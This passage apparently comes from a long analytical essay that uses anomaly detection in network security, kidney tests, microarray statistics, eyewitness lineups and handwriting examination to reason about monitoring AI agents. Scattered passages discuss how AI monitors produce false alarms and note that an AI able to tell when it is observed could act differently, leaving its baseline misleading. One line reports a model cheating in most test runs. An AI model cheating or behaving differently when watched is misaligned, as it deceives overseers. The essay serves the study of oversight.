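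### Varying regularity on purpose

Maxion and Tan (2000), in *Benchmarking Anomaly-Based Detection Systems*, had avoided such problems by generating their own data. They produced streams of symbols from tables of the probability that one symbol follows another, so they could set a stream's regularity anywhere from fully predictable to fully random. They inserted the anomalies themselves and therefore knew which alarms were correct. When they ran a probabilistic detector on 165 of these datasets, its performance varied by up to a factor of ten, and false alarms became more frequent as the data became less regular.

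Suppose, for example, that a detector watches a stream of eight symbols and flags any step with a probability below 5%. In a regular stream, each symbol has a usual successor that follows it 98% of the time, and the other seven possibilities share the remaining 2%, so the detector raises a false alarm on 2% of steps. If the usual successor follows only 70% of the time, the other seven have a probability of about 4% each, and the detector raises a false alarm on 30% of steps. A lower cutoff would reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss any misbehaviour that takes the form of a moderately rare step.

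Lee and Xiang took this result as a reason to doubt the common practice of using one detector in many environments. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues that current benchmarks still do not reflect how much anomalies differ between applications, and calls for tests that capture each application's relevant characteristics.

### Anomalies that a detector cannot see

Regularity does not help if a detector's description of behaviour leaves out the feature that changes. Tan and Maxion showed this in *Why 6?* (2002) using stide, a well-known detector from the University of New Mexico. Stide stores every sequence of a fixed length that occurs in normal logs and flags any sequence it has not stored. Earlier researchers had found by trial and error that stide needed sequences of at least six system calls to detect something in every attack log they had, but nobody knew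 why.

The explanation is the same as for the word model that accepted "how is blue". Tan and Maxion call such a phrase a minimal foreign sequence, which means that it never occurs in the normal record, although all its shorter parts do.

To test this, Tan and Maxion trained stide on a stream of a million symbols, 98% of which repeated the numbers 1 to 8 in order. Each test stream contained only this repetition and one inserted minimal foreign sequence of two to nine symbols. Testing each sequence length with every window length from 2 to 15 gave 112 combinations. Stide detected the inserted sequence only if its window was at least as long as the sequence, so it missed the sequence in 28 combinations. In those cases its score stayed at zero throughout, so changing the alarm threshold could not help.

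The background in these tests varied about as little as possible, but in a quarter of them this gave stide no advantage. A second detector, which estimated how probable each symbol was given the preceding ones, received the same data and found the inserted sequence in all 112 combinations, so the difficulty was not intrinsic in the sense defined earlier.

Tan and Maxion then looked for minimal foreign sequences in the New Mexico attack logs. One log contained only one such sequence, the six calls *fork, connect, close, close, connect, open*. Every other attack log they list contained at least one of length two. The number six therefore came from one log in one collection. Tan and Maxion also point out that nobody had shown these sequences came from the attacks. The six-call sequence might have been ordinary behaviour that the normal logs happened not to include.

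In another experiment, the regularity of the data made no difference to stide's performance. Tan and Maxion used 11 pairs of training and test streams, ranging from highly regular to completely random, and inserted a symbol that never occurred in training. Stide caught it every time, with no false alarms. The theory predicts this, because an output that the normal system never produces is conclusive however variable the rest of the behaviour is. The experiment therefore does not contradict Maxion and Tan's earlier result, which came from a detector that relies on probabilities.

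Tan and Maxion also raised a problem with measuring regularity. They generated 100,000 random symbols from an alphabet of 53 and calculated conditional entropy at different sequence lengths. The entropy dropped to zero at a length of six, much as it had in the sendmail logs, although random data have no regularity.

The drop results from having too little data. There are about 418 million possible runs of five symbols from an alphabet of 53, so nearly every run in a stream of 100,000 occurs only once. The record contains a single continuation for each run, which makes the next symbol look perfectly predictable. One of the sendmail logs that Lee and Xiang used had only 293 entries, so their entropy estimate may make sendmail look more regular than it is. Their finding that attack logs produced more errors does not depend on that estimate.

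### Abnormal and malicious behaviour

All of these experiments count a detector as successful if it finds something unusual. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) question whether that is the right goal. They trace the idea to a 1987 paper in which Dorothy Denning proposed that exploiting a weakness in a system involves using it abnormally. They think this may have been true of single machines at the time but argue that it is not true of modern networks.

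Many anomalies are harmless. In a 1990 study of a university department's network, the causes of unusual traffic included a malfunctioning device, a new communication protocol and a graduate student's project. Harmful activity can also be common. On one day at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 138 outside machines each scanned at least 25,000 of the laboratory's addresses. They made about eight million connection attempts, more than twice the number of incoming connections that succeeded. A baseline recorded that day would include scanning as normal traffic.

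Gates and Taylor object that the curve for harmful cases may not lie to the right of the curve for harmless ones. If harmful behaviour looks more ordinary than harmless behaviour, an anomaly detector's AUROC falls below 0.5, and a narrower baseline will not fix this. An AI system could have the same problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most of its runs in Gray Swan's tests, so a detector trained on those runs might well flag honest work as anomalous.

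Organizations also differ in what they consider harmful. Gates and Taylor give the example of peer-to-peer file sharing, which may be forbidden on a military network but regarded as ordinary use at a university. They suggest deciding which harmful activities matter, working out which characteristics of those activities would look unusual, and then building a detector for those characteristics.

Their article also weakens some of the evidence for regularity. Lee and Xiang used simulated network traffic from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and later critics found that the data contained too few types of traffic and too few harmless anomalies. Real networks vary more between sites and over time, so a detector may perform well on the simulated traffic partly because the baseline is artificially uniform.

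### Personal baselines in medicine

Laboratory medicine has better measurements of normal variation than computer security does, because researchers can take repeated blood samples from healthy volunteers. They usually express variation as a coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. The within-person CV measures how much one person's results fluctuate around their own average, and the between-person CV measures how much those averages differ across people.

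The index of individuality is the within-person CV divided by the between-person CV. The statistician Eugene Harris showed in the 1970s that this ratio determines how useful a population reference range is. When the index is below about 0.6, each healthy person's results cover only a small part of the range, so a result can be very abnormal for that person and still fall within it. When the index is above about 1.4, each person's results spread over most of the range, and the range works reasonably well for everybody.

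Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, has a low index. In healthy adults, the within-person CV is roughly 5% and the between-person CV is roughly 15%, so the index is about 0.33. If the population average is 80 micromoles per litre and the measurement itself adds a CV of 2%, 95% of healthy people fall between about 55 and 105.

If a man's creatinine normally averages 65 and rises to 95, it is still well within the population range. But it has risen by 46%, and because creatinine is roughly inversely proportional to the rate at which the kidneys filter blood, he may have lost almost a third of his kidney function.

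The reference change value, or RCV, is the smallest difference between two results from the same person that chance is unlikely to explain. The formula is

RCV = √2 × *z* × √(CV_A² + CV_I²),

where CV_A is the variation of the measurement, CV_I is the variation within a person, and *z* is 1.96 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. The factor √2 appears because both results fluctuate. For creatinine, the RCV is 1.414 × 1.96 × √(2² + 5²), or about 15%. For a man whose earlier result was 65, any result above about 75 is therefore a significant rise.

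The same figures show how much a personal baseline is worth. Suppose a patient's creatinine rises by 16 micromoles per litre, or 20% of the population average, and the doctor accepts a false-alarm rate of 2.5% for rises. The hit rates are approximately:

| The doctor compares the new result with | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| The upper limit of the population range | 24% |
| One earlier result from the same patient | 75% |
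| The average of four earlier results | 91% |
| The patient's true average | 96% |

Low within-person variation is useful only because the doctor has the patient's earlier results. If the doctor compares a result with the population range instead, each patient's steadiness hardly matters, because most of the spread in that range comes from differences between patients. Lee and Xiang saw a similar effect when they split network traffic by machine.

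A personal baseline is less useful for a more variable test. The within-person CV of iron in the blood is roughly 25%, about as large as the variation between people, so its RCV is about 70%. If measurement error is negligible and the index is exactly 1, comparing a new result with a single earlier one is no better than comparing it with the population average, because the difference between two results from one person varies as much as results across the whole population.

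Guidelines for acute kidney injury already rely on personal baselines. One widely used criterion is a rise in creatinine of at least 26.5 micromoles per litre within 48 hours, wherever the patient's results fall in the population range. The man in the example would meet this criterion if his creatinine rose from 65 to 95 in two days.

Doctors rarely have enough results to estimate how much a particular patient varies, so the RCV relies on an average from healthy volunteers. It therefore triggers too many alarms for patients who naturally fluctuate more than the volunteers, and it detects changes in steadier patients later than it could. The alternative is to estimate each patient's variation from two or three results. Genetics researchers tried something very similar with genes, and it produced misleading findings.

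### Genes that only looked steady

Around 2000, researchers began using microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. They typically compared a few treated samples with a few untreated ones to find genes whose activity had changed. The obvious method was to run a *t*-test on each gene, dividing the difference between the two averages by its estimated standard error. Because the chips were expensive, that estimate often came from only three samples in each group.

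Estimates from so few samples are unreliable. If 10,000 genes all have the same true variance and none responds to the treatment, then with three samples in each group, about 175 genes will have an estimated variance less than a tenth of the true value, and about two will have one less than a hundredth. A small estimate makes the denominator of *t* small, so a trivial difference between the groups can produce a very large score.

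Two hypothetical genes illustrate the problem. Their activity is measured on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so a difference of 1 is a doubling and a difference of 0.1 is a change of about 7%.

| | Gene A | Gene B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between groups | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Estimated standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary *t* | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| SAM score, with a constant of 0.1 | 0.86 | 2.9 |
| Moderated *t* | 0.86 | 4.8 |

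If gene A's true standard deviation is 0.2, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.1, and gene A ranks first by the ordinary *t* only because its six measurements happened to agree closely. A correctly calculated *t*-test allows for uncertainty in the estimated standard deviation when it converts a score to a probability. But with thousands of genes, many such accidents still end up near the top of the list, where researchers look for discoveries.

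In 2001, Virginia Tusher, Robert Tibshirani and Gilbert Chu proposed a correction as part of significance analysis of microarrays (SAM). SAM adds a small constant to every gene's standard error before dividing by it, so that no gene scores high merely because its standard error is tiny. It chooses the constant from the data to make the spread of scores as similar as possible for genes with low and high standard errors. It then shuffles the sample labels repeatedly to estimate how many high scores would occur by chance.

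Tusher and her colleagues applied SAM to human cells exposed to radiation. It identified 34 genes as having changed in activity, of which an estimated 12% were false discoveries. Two conventional methods that ignored variance and selected genes only by the size of the change did worse, with estimated false discovery rates of 60% and 84%.

The moderated *t*-statistic, which the statistician Gordon Smyth developed into a widely used form in 2004, combines each gene's own variance with a typical variance for all the genes:

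*s̃*² = (*d*₀*s*₀² + *ds*²) / (*d*₀ + *d*).

Here *s*² is the gene's own variance estimate, and *d* is its degrees of freedom, which measure how much data it is based on. The typical variance is *s*₀², and *d*₀ is the weight it receives. The method estimates *d*₀ from how much the variances appear to differ between genes. In the table, the typical standard deviation is 0.2, and both *d* and *d*₀ are 4. Gene A's estimated standard deviation rises from 0.02 to 0.14, so its score falls sharply. Gene B's estimate falls slightly, so its score rises.

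Both corrections can miss real effects. Some genes vary very little, and for them a change of 7% might be important. If gene A's true standard deviation is 0.02, the moderated *t* has missed a real effect that more data would reveal. With 30 samples in each group and the same estimates, the moderated *t* depends far more on the gene's own variance and rises to 7.1.

A monitor for an AI agent could easily make the same mistake as the early microarray studies. Suppose it tracks 1,000 features, such as message length or the number of files opened, and estimates the mean and standard deviation of each from five normal runs. It then flags any feature more than three standard deviations from its mean. With the true means and standard deviations, a normal run would trigger about three flags. With estimates from five runs, it triggers about 52, even if every feature follows a bell curve. Most of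 these false alarms come from features that happened to vary little in the five runs, which made their estimated standard deviations too small.

### When low variance helps

Together, these studies support the intuition that deviations stand out against a steady background, but only if the baseline describes the particular system being monitored, rests on enough data to distinguish real steadiness from luck, and remains valid.

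For an AI system, the first condition probably rules out a single baseline for many models or many kinds of task. An agent that writes terse code and long emails may look erratic in a pooled log but very regular once the monitor separates the two activities. Each separate baseline is then based on less data, so a reasonable compromise may be to keep a separate average for each activity but pool the variances, as in the moderated *t*.

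The last condition is harder to meet, since a baseline can move for reasons unrelated to harm. During pregnancy, the kidneys filter more blood and creatinine normally falls, so a result that matches the woman's level before pregnancy could be a sign of kidney disease even though it looks steady. Network traffic also changes, and Gates and Taylor find that researchers seldom explain how they would retrain a detector when it does. Frequent retraining is also risky, because harmful behaviour that develops gradually can become part of the new baseline.

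Even a personal, precise and current baseline is of little use if the harmful change hardly affects the measurement. Blood calcium, for example, varies by only about 2% within a healthy person because hormones regulate it closely. When someone becomes short of vitamin D and absorbs too little calcium from food, the parathyroid glands release more hormone, which draws calcium out of the bones, so the level in the blood often stays normal while the bones weaken. A doctor who suspects this measures vitamin D and parathyroid hormone.

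Calcium levels vary little because the body compensates for disturbances, and the same compensation hides the disease. Creatinine levels are also fairly steady, but kidney damage usually changes them by much more than their normal variation.

### Sources that react to being watched

In all three fields, the process that produces the data is largely unaffected by the monitor. A laboratory's cutoff does not change how a kidney works, and a researcher's choice of statistic does not change a gene's activity. Maxion and Tan inserted their own anomalies, and Lee and Xiang used recorded attack logs, which could not change in response to a detector. Intruders are an exception, and Gates and Taylor complain that many studies of network monitoring give too little weight to their ability to hide among normal traffic. But even an intruder is usually compared with a baseline that other people's behaviour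 created.

The calculations above treat the width of the normal curve and the size of the harmful shift as separate, measurable quantities. That assumption may fail for an AI system that could tell when it was being observed, because the system would produce both the baseline and any departure from it. If its behaviour depends on whether a monitor is present, the record covers only the monitored condition, and low variance there is not evidence of low variance elsewhere. None of these studies can show how often that happens or how large the difference would be.

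Blood pressure is one well-studied medical measurement that can change in response to observation, though patients don't intend it to. Some people have high blood pressure only when a doctor measures it. Others have masked hypertension, in which readings are normal in the clinic and high at home or at work. Taking more readings in the clinic would make the clinic average more precise but would still miss masked hypertension. Doctors detect it by having patients wear a device that takes readings throughout an ordinary day and night.

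## What eyewitness and face-recognition experiments show

An eyewitness must judge whether the face in a photograph is the culprit's, whereas a doctor tracking a patient's creatinine knows that every sample came from the same person. How hard the eyewitness's task is depends on how much the culprit's appearance varies and how many other people look like him. Psychologists have measured both effects, often using the same signal detection theory that applies to monitors.

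### A lineup as a detection problem

In a typical police lineup, the witness sees the faces of one suspect, who may be guilty or innocent, and five fillers, people the police know are innocent. The witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler or reject the whole lineup. In a showup, the police show the witness only the suspect.

Wixted and Mickes (2014), in *A Signal-Detection-Based Diagnostic-Feature Model of Eyewitness Identification*, assume that a witness scores each face in a lineup by how well it matches their memory of the culprit. Guilty suspects score higher on average than innocent people, but the two distributions overlap. In a fair lineup, an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, so his score comes from the same distribution as theirs. In an unfair lineup, he looks more like the culprit than they do, so his distribution lies between theirs and that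 of guilty suspects.

A plausible rule is for the witness to pick the best match if its score exceeds a criterion. Wixted and Mickes acknowledge that nobody knows which rule witnesses use, but they cite simulations in which several reasonable rules produced very similar ROC curves.

Yang, Burke and Healy (2025), in *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification*, set out the mathematics of this rule. Suppose that every curve has a standard deviation of 1, guilty suspects score 2 units higher than everybody else on average, and the criterion is 1 unit above the innocent average. In a fair lineup of six, the witness then responds as follows (figures rounded):

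| Response | Suspect guilty | Suspect innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the suspect | 73% | 11% |
| Picks a filler | 21% | 54% |
| Rejects the lineup | 7% | 35% |

Fillers attract so many picks because only the best match among them counts. The best of five fillers scores 1.16 units above the average filler. A similar effect occurs when a monitor ranks an agent's runs and sends the top one to a reviewer. Among 1,000 harmless runs whose scores follow a bell curve, the highest will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so it will look suspicious to a reviewer who sees only that run.

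Witnesses may also compare the faces with one another. Yang and colleagues describe a model in which the witness subtracts the lineup's average score from each face's score. This helps when something shifts all six scores together, for example if every face seems vaguely familiar to the witness. The subtraction raises d′ from 2 to about 2.6 if half the variance in the scores is common to all six faces, but lowers it to about 1.8 if none is, because the average adds noise. A monitor could gain in the same way by comparing an agent's run with other runs of the same task, if the task affects all their scores alike.

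### Features that everyone shares

Wixted and Mickes also propose the diagnostic-feature-detection hypothesis to explain why lineups help witnesses. If a witness sees a young white man with an oval face and small eyes rob a shop, the police will look for young white men, so the suspect and the fillers will all be young and white, whether or not the suspect is guilty. Only face shape and eye size can help to separate a guilty suspect from an innocent one.

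In their example, a feature that matches the robber adds 1 to the score on average, with a standard deviation of 1.25. A feature that does not match adds 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the witness adds up all four features, innocent suspects average 2 and guilty suspects average 4. If the witness ignores age and race, the averages are 0 and 2. The gap is the same, but the scores no longer include noise from two useless features, so a version of d′ that allows for distributions of unequal width rises from 0.84 to 1.25.

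According to the hypothesis, a witness who sees six young white men side by side realises that age and race won't help identify the culprit, while a witness who sees one face alone gets no such hint. Wixted and Mickes cite an experiment by Scott Gronlund and colleagues in which witnesses saw the faces one at a time. Witnesses did about as well as with a showup when the suspect always came second, and about as well as with six faces at once when he always came fifth, presumably because they had by then noticed what the faces had in common.

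The loss in a showup is not intrinsic in the sense used here. A witness who knew how the police had chosen the suspect could ignore age and race without seeing any fillers, and would reach the same 1.25.

People who review alarms could make the same mistake as the showup witness. If a first filter forwards only runs in which an agent deleted a file, every run in the reviewer's queue contains a deletion, so the presence of one can't separate harmful runs from harmless ones. A reviewer who keeps reacting to it will have less attention for details that can tell the runs apart.

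### Suspects who stand out

In 1986, a woman picked Leonard Callace out of a lineup as her attacker. She had described a man with a full beard, and Callace was the only one of the six men with a full beard. He spent six years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. *Unfair lineups make witnesses more likely to confuse innocent and guilty suspects* (Colloff, Wade and Strange, 2016) uses the case to introduce a test of the hypothesis with 8,925 participants.

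Each participant watched one of four 30-second videos of a staged crime. The culprit had a distinctive facial feature and was visible for 5 to 16 seconds. After eight minutes of unrelated tasks, the participant saw six photographs, with or without the culprit among them. In the unfair lineups, only the suspect had the feature, even when he was innocent. For the fair lineups, the researchers either copied the feature onto every face or hid that area on every face, by pixelating it or covering it with a black rectangle.

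The three fair methods gave similar results. The table compares the first of them with the unfair lineup:

| Response | Fair, guilty | Fair, innocent | Unfair, guilty | Unfair, innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the suspect | 31% | 9% | 57% | 36% |
| Picks a filler | 34% | 46% | 19% | 22% |
| Rejects the lineup | 35% | 45% | 25% | 43% |

The fair lineups without the culprit had no designated innocent suspect, so Colloff and colleagues estimated how many times one would have been picked by dividing the number of wrong picks by six. This estimate should be accurate on average because all six faces came at random from the same pool.

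Making the suspect stand out raised both rates, as a looser criterion would. To test whether witnesses also became worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones, Colloff and colleagues drew ROC curves from the confidence ratings and compared the areas under them for false-identification rates up to 9%. The area was 0.008 for the unfair lineups and 0.015 or 0.016 for the fair ones. Dividing by 0.09 gives the average share of culprits identified over that range, which was about 9% in the unfair lineups and about 18% in the fair ones. Guessing would give 4.5%.

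Witnesses did not seem to notice the problem with unfair lineups, in which the suspect stood out. At every level of confidence, picks from these lineups were less accurate than picks from fair ones, so a witness who was 90% sure deserved less trust if the lineup was unfair.

Other experiments support the hypothesis, but the mechanism remains uncertain. *Lineup fairness* (Carlson, Jones and colleagues, 2019) used computer-generated faces and found that witnesses discriminated better as the number of features that differed between the faces rose from one to three. Fillers can therefore be too similar to the suspect, since even a witness with a good memory needs some difference to tell them apart. *Testing encoding specificity and the diagnostic feature-detection theory of eyewitness identification* (Carlson, Hemby and colleagues, 2021) varied whether the outer part of the face was visible during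 the crime and in the later test, and also reported support for the hypothesis, from 19,414 participants.

Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues (2026), in *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?*, tracked the eyes of 100 participants while they looked at lineups. In some lineups the researchers had copied the target's eyes, nose or mouth onto all six faces. Participants were more accurate with these lineups, as the hypothesis suggests. But they spent no less time looking at the shared feature, and where they looked did not predict whether they were right. They may have picked the target because his face looked the most natural, since the copied feature was really his. Every lineup contained the target and participants had to choose somebody, so the experiment can't show whether shared features protect innocent suspects.

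### The dispute over ROC curves for lineups

Some eyewitness researchers reject ROC analysis, the method behind these results. Wells, Smith and Smalarz (2015), in *ROC analysis of lineups obscures information*, object that an ROC curve needs two kinds of response, whereas a witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler or reject the lineup. Researchers usually plot only suspect picks and group filler picks with rejections, although each can be evidence that the suspect is innocent.

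The likelihood ratio shows how much evidence the curve leaves out. In the fair lineups in the table above, witnesses were 3.4 times as likely to pick the suspect when he was guilty, but only 1.3 times as likely to reject the lineup when he was innocent, so the curve loses little by leaving out rejections. In the unfair lineups, the ratios were 1.6 for a pick and 1.7 for a rejection, so the rejections were slightly more informative than the picks that the curve includes.

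In 2017, Andrew Smith and colleagues raised a second objection to Colloff's experiment, based on filler siphoning. Fillers take picks that would otherwise have gone to the suspect, and they take more when he is innocent. A fair lineup could therefore produce better results even if witnesses were no better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones.

In the earlier example, a witness who saw the suspect alone and kept the same criterion would pick 84% of guilty suspects and 16% of innocent ones. Adding five fillers lowers these rates to 73% and 11%, a drop of about a seventh for the guilty and a third for the innocent, while d′ stays at 2.

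Colloff, Wade and colleagues (2018), in *Filler siphoning theory does not predict the effect of lineup fairness*, reply that siphoning resembles a stricter criterion and is compatible with d′ rising, falling or staying the same. The example supports them, because a showup witness strict enough to pick only 11% of innocent suspects would still pick 78% of guilty ones, compared with 73% in the lineup. Siphoning therefore does not raise the ROC curve in this simple model. *The impact of fillers on lineup performance*, a simulation study, likewise found siphoning too weak to explain the measured advantage of lineups over showups. Its simulations came closer to that advantage when witnesses differed in how strict they were, which made showups worse and hardly affected lineups.

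Colloff and colleagues also ran a new experiment in which each of 2,078 participants saw one suspect and no fillers. The suspect's distinctive feature was either visible or absent. Estimated discriminability was 0.92 when the feature was visible and 1.13 when it was absent. Siphoning can't explain this difference, because there was nobody else to pick.

Part of the dispute was about modelling. Smith and colleagues fitted a different model to the 2016 data and concluded that witnesses discriminated better in unfair lineups. Their analysis treated innocent suspects and fillers as one group, although in the unfair lineups only the innocent suspects shared the culprit's feature. Colloff and colleagues report that when they separated the two groups, both models showed better discrimination in the fair lineups.

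Before ROC analysis, researchers compared lineups by the diagnosticity ratio, the rate of correct identifications divided by the rate of false ones. Rotello and Chen (2016), in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, point out that this ratio also merges filler picks with rejections. The ratio changes with the criterion, too. In an example from Wixted and Mickes, it rises from 1.9 to 12.5 as witnesses become more cautious, although they are no better at telling guilty from innocent. Wixted and Mickes (2015) note that a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed ROC analysis over the ratio in 2014.

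Some of the disagreement comes from using "discriminability" for two quantities. Wixted and Mickes (2018), in *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability*, distinguish the area under the curve, which measures how well a procedure sorts suspects in practice, from d′, which measures how far apart the underlying scores are. The two usually agree, but in the example the lineup and the showup have the same d′ and the lineup has the lower curve. Yang and colleagues add that the curves rely on witnesses using the same kind of rule to make their pick and to rate their confidence, which may not be true.

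To tell whether one AI system is intrinsically harder to monitor than another, a researcher needs to measure how well the underlying scores are separated. A curve that also reflects the review procedure can mislead.

### Typical faces and crowding

The distinctive feature misled Colloff's witnesses because the innocent suspect had it too. A distinctive feature usually helps recognition when only one person has it. Leah Light and colleagues found in 1979 that people recognised unusual faces better than typical ones, and attributed this to typical faces being more similar to one another. *Investigating the neural effects of typicality and predictability* reviews later research which also found that people recognise typical faces less accurately, and that they more often mistake a new face for one they have seen when it is typical.

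Tim Valentine offered an influential explanation in 1991, describing faces as points in a space whose dimensions are the features that distinguish them, such as the width of the nose or the distance between the eyes. Most faces lie near the centre of this face-space, so a typical face has many close neighbours and an unusual one has few. Memory records positions imprecisely, and an error of a given size is more likely to lead to the wrong face where faces are crowded together.

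A simplified version with two dimensions shows how strong crowding can be. Suppose that faces follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 on each dimension, and that a witness remembers all faces equally precisely, confusing any two that are less than half a unit apart. The witness would then confuse a perfectly average face with about 12% of strangers, but a face 2.5 units from the centre with about 0.6%, roughly 19 times fewer.

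Crowding makes typical faces harder to identify, but not harder to process in general. *The role of expansion and adaptability of face-space for individual differences*, a 2025 study, confirmed earlier findings that people are faster to detect a typical face as a face than a distinctive one.

John Vokey and Don Read found in 1992 that typicality has two parts, memorability and a general sense of familiarity, which they separated statistically using people's ratings of faces on several scales. Typical faces tended to be less memorable and seem more familiar, and both qualities contributed to recognition errors. If a face would seem familiar anyway, witnesses are more likely to say they saw it, whether or not they did. Familiarity therefore works like a looser criterion for certain faces, whereas low memorability makes seen and unseen faces harder to tell apart.

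Typicality, or how much a face resembles other people's, is separate from blandness. Whether a face is very ordinary or striking, it may look different in every photograph or always look the same.

### Many photographs of one face

In *Variability in photos of the same face*, Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) studied how photos of the same person vary. They downloaded 20 photos of each of two Dutch celebrities, shuffled them together and asked 20 British students, who knew neither woman, to sort the 40 photos into piles, one for each person. The students did not know how many people there were.

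The median number of piles was 7.5, with a range from 3 to 16, and nobody found the correct answer of two. Almost all the errors came from splitting photographs of one woman into several piles. On average, each student put both women in the same pile less than once. Twenty Dutch participants who knew the celebrities made a median of two piles, and almost all of them sorted the pictures perfectly. The photographs therefore contained enough information, but the students did not know how each face could vary.

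Some of that variation came from changes in the lighting and the camera, which Jenkins and colleagues distinguish from changes in the women's faces, such as expression and age.

In another experiment, participants rated the attractiveness of people who each appeared in several photographs. The ratings varied more between photographs of the same person than between different people, which laboratory medicine would describe as an index of individuality above 1. A single photograph was therefore a poor guide to how attractive participants generally found that person.

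*Understanding face identification through within-person variability in appearance* notes that people viewing unfamiliar faces also often mistake different people for one in matching tasks, where they decide whether two photographs show the same person. The sorting task probably encouraged the opposite error, splitting one person's photographs into several piles, because it set no limit on the number of piles.

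Later studies looked at how unfamiliar faces become familiar. Ritchie and Burton taught people names for new faces, using either varied photographs from the internet or the same number of photographs from a single event. People who learned from varied photographs were more accurate in a later test. *Expressive Faces Confuse Identity* describes a similar result by Jennifer Murphy and colleagues, in which people learned a face better from more photographs even though total viewing time was the same.

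Labels also help. Andrews and Burton (2013), in *The Role of Within-Person Variability in Forming Stable Face Representations*, repeated the sorting task but told half the participants that there were exactly two people. These participants were more accurate than the others in a later matching test. Knowing that two dissimilar pictures show the same person seems to teach people which differences they can ignore.

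The same applies to a monitor's baseline. Suppose an agent's score has a standard deviation of 1 within a day, and its daily average has a standard deviation of 2 across days. A monitor that learns the baseline from one day, and sets its limits three within-day standard deviations from that day's average, will flag about 32% of normal outputs on other days. If it learns from many days, its limits will be about 6.7 units from the long-run average instead of 3, and it will flag about 0.3%. The wider limits are correct but will miss smaller changes.

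All the faces in these studies varied in real life, and the experimenters changed only how much of that variation people saw beforehand. The studies therefore do not show that a variable source is easier to learn than a stable one. If a man looked identical in every photograph, one picture would be enough to learn his face. Varied examples help because the source varies, so a truly bland system would need fewer of them.

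### Resemblance and variation are separate problems

If two people's average appearances are 2 units apart on a single scale and each varies with a standard deviation of 1, the d′ for telling them apart is 2. It falls to 1 if either the averages are only 1 unit apart or the standard deviation doubles. An observer with a single photograph does equally badly in both cases.

When two sources resemble each other, the observer needs to find a feature on which they differ, as the diagnostic-feature hypothesis suggests. More examples of the features they share will not help. The observer does need more examples when a single source varies a great deal, and these must be reliably labeled to show which changes are normal for that source.

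Experience may also help people tell similar faces apart. *How familiarity warps representation in the face space* proposes that a familiar face comes to occupy a larger region of face-space, as if it had fewer neighbours, even when it is close to the average. A parent of identical twins has presumably learned to use differences that strangers overlook.

Blandness reduces only one of these difficulties. If two AI models give the same standard answer to most questions, a monitor can soon learn what either normally does, but may be unable to tell which of them wrote a particular answer.

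### Where the comparison with monitoring fails

The evidence on typical faces is no reason to think that an agent with an ordinary style can misbehave more easily under a monitor that reads its actions. Witnesses have to identify a person, but a monitor usually has to judge conduct, because the log normally records which agent took an action. A guard who watches a thief take money can easily see that it is a theft, even if the thief has an ordinary face that may be hard to identify afterwards.

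Much of the difficulty for witnesses also comes from memory. Colloff's participants saw the culprit for a few seconds, did something else for eight minutes and then had to compare six faces with what they remembered. A monitor with complete logs can reread the same action, compare it with thousands of earlier ones and apply the same criterion each time. Such a monitor has no direct counterpart to crowding in memory, but its data can still be crowded. If a harmful action looks almost the same in the log as many harmless ones, the monitor cannot tell them apart by recalling them perfectly.

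The comparison fits better when identity is in question, such as when an investigator finds an unsigned message and wants to know which of several agents wrote it. The investigator has to consider how much each agent's writing varies and how closely the agents resemble one another, and may have only a few lines to work with.

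## What forensic identification shows about sparse evidence

Forensic examiners often have only a few lines of writing or part of a fingerprint. They compare it with samples from a known person and give an opinion on whether it came from that person. Several large experiments have measured how often examiners are wrong and how often they decline to answer. These results show how careful observers handle sparse evidence.

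### Similarity and typicality

The strength of a match is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the trace if the suspect left it divided by its probability if somebody else did. The best possible monitor uses the same kind of ratio, but in forensics the second probability is an average over everyone else who might have left the trace. The first probability depends on how similar the trace is to the suspect's samples, allowing for how much the suspect varies. The second depends on how typical the trace is, and therefore on how much people differ.

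Handwriting slant is a simple example. Suppose writers' usual slants follow a bell curve with an average of 10 degrees to the right and a standard deviation of 8 degrees, and each writer's slant varies from note to note with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. An anonymous note slants 1 degree further from the vertical than the suspect's writing usually does. The table gives the likelihood ratio for a suspect with an average slant and for one with a rare slant. The last column assumes that the suspect's slant varies three times as much as other writers' slants do.

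| Suspect's usual slant | Suspect varies by 2 degrees | Suspect varies by 6 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees right (average) | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| 10 degrees left (rare) | 93 | 35 |

The match is equally close in both rows, but it is about 25 times stronger as evidence when the slant is rare. If the suspect is one of 100 people who were equally likely to have written the note, the match raises the probability that the suspect wrote it from 1% to about 4% for the average slant and to about 48% for the rare one.

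Variation in a suspect's own handwriting makes both a match and a mismatch weaker evidence. Suppose a suspect's writing usually slants 10 degrees to the right and a note slants 15. If the suspect's slant is steady, this mismatch counts against their having written the note by a factor of almost five. It is almost no evidence if their slant is more variable.

A writer whose handwriting varies little is bland in the sense used here, which helps the examiner. But an average slant is not distinctive even when it is consistent, just as a typical face is easy to confuse with others even if it looks the same in every photograph. Terseness limits the number of features to compare. If the features are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two features with ratios of 3.7 each give a combined ratio of about 13, and five give more than 600.

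### Simple signatures

A signature is a short piece of writing, and some contain little more than a wavy line. In the 1990s Bryan Found and Doug Rogers, of La Trobe University in Australia, proposed that the strength of an examiner's opinion should depend on how complex the signature is. With colleagues, they developed a way to estimate complexity by counting how often the line turns and crosses itself. Each turn or crossing is one more detail that a forger has to copy and that another writer is unlikely to share by chance.

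In 2002, Sita, Found and Rogers asked examiners and laypeople to judge 150 genuine and simulated signatures. The examiners were wrong in 3.4% of their opinions and the laypeople in 19.3%, partly because the examiners more often declined to decide. The examiners also gave more correct opinions on highly complex signatures than on simpler ones. Skill varied widely between examiners. *The Initial Profiling Trial of a Program to Characterize Forensic Handwriting Examiners* (Found and Rogers, 2003) studied this variation for both signatures and ordinary text.

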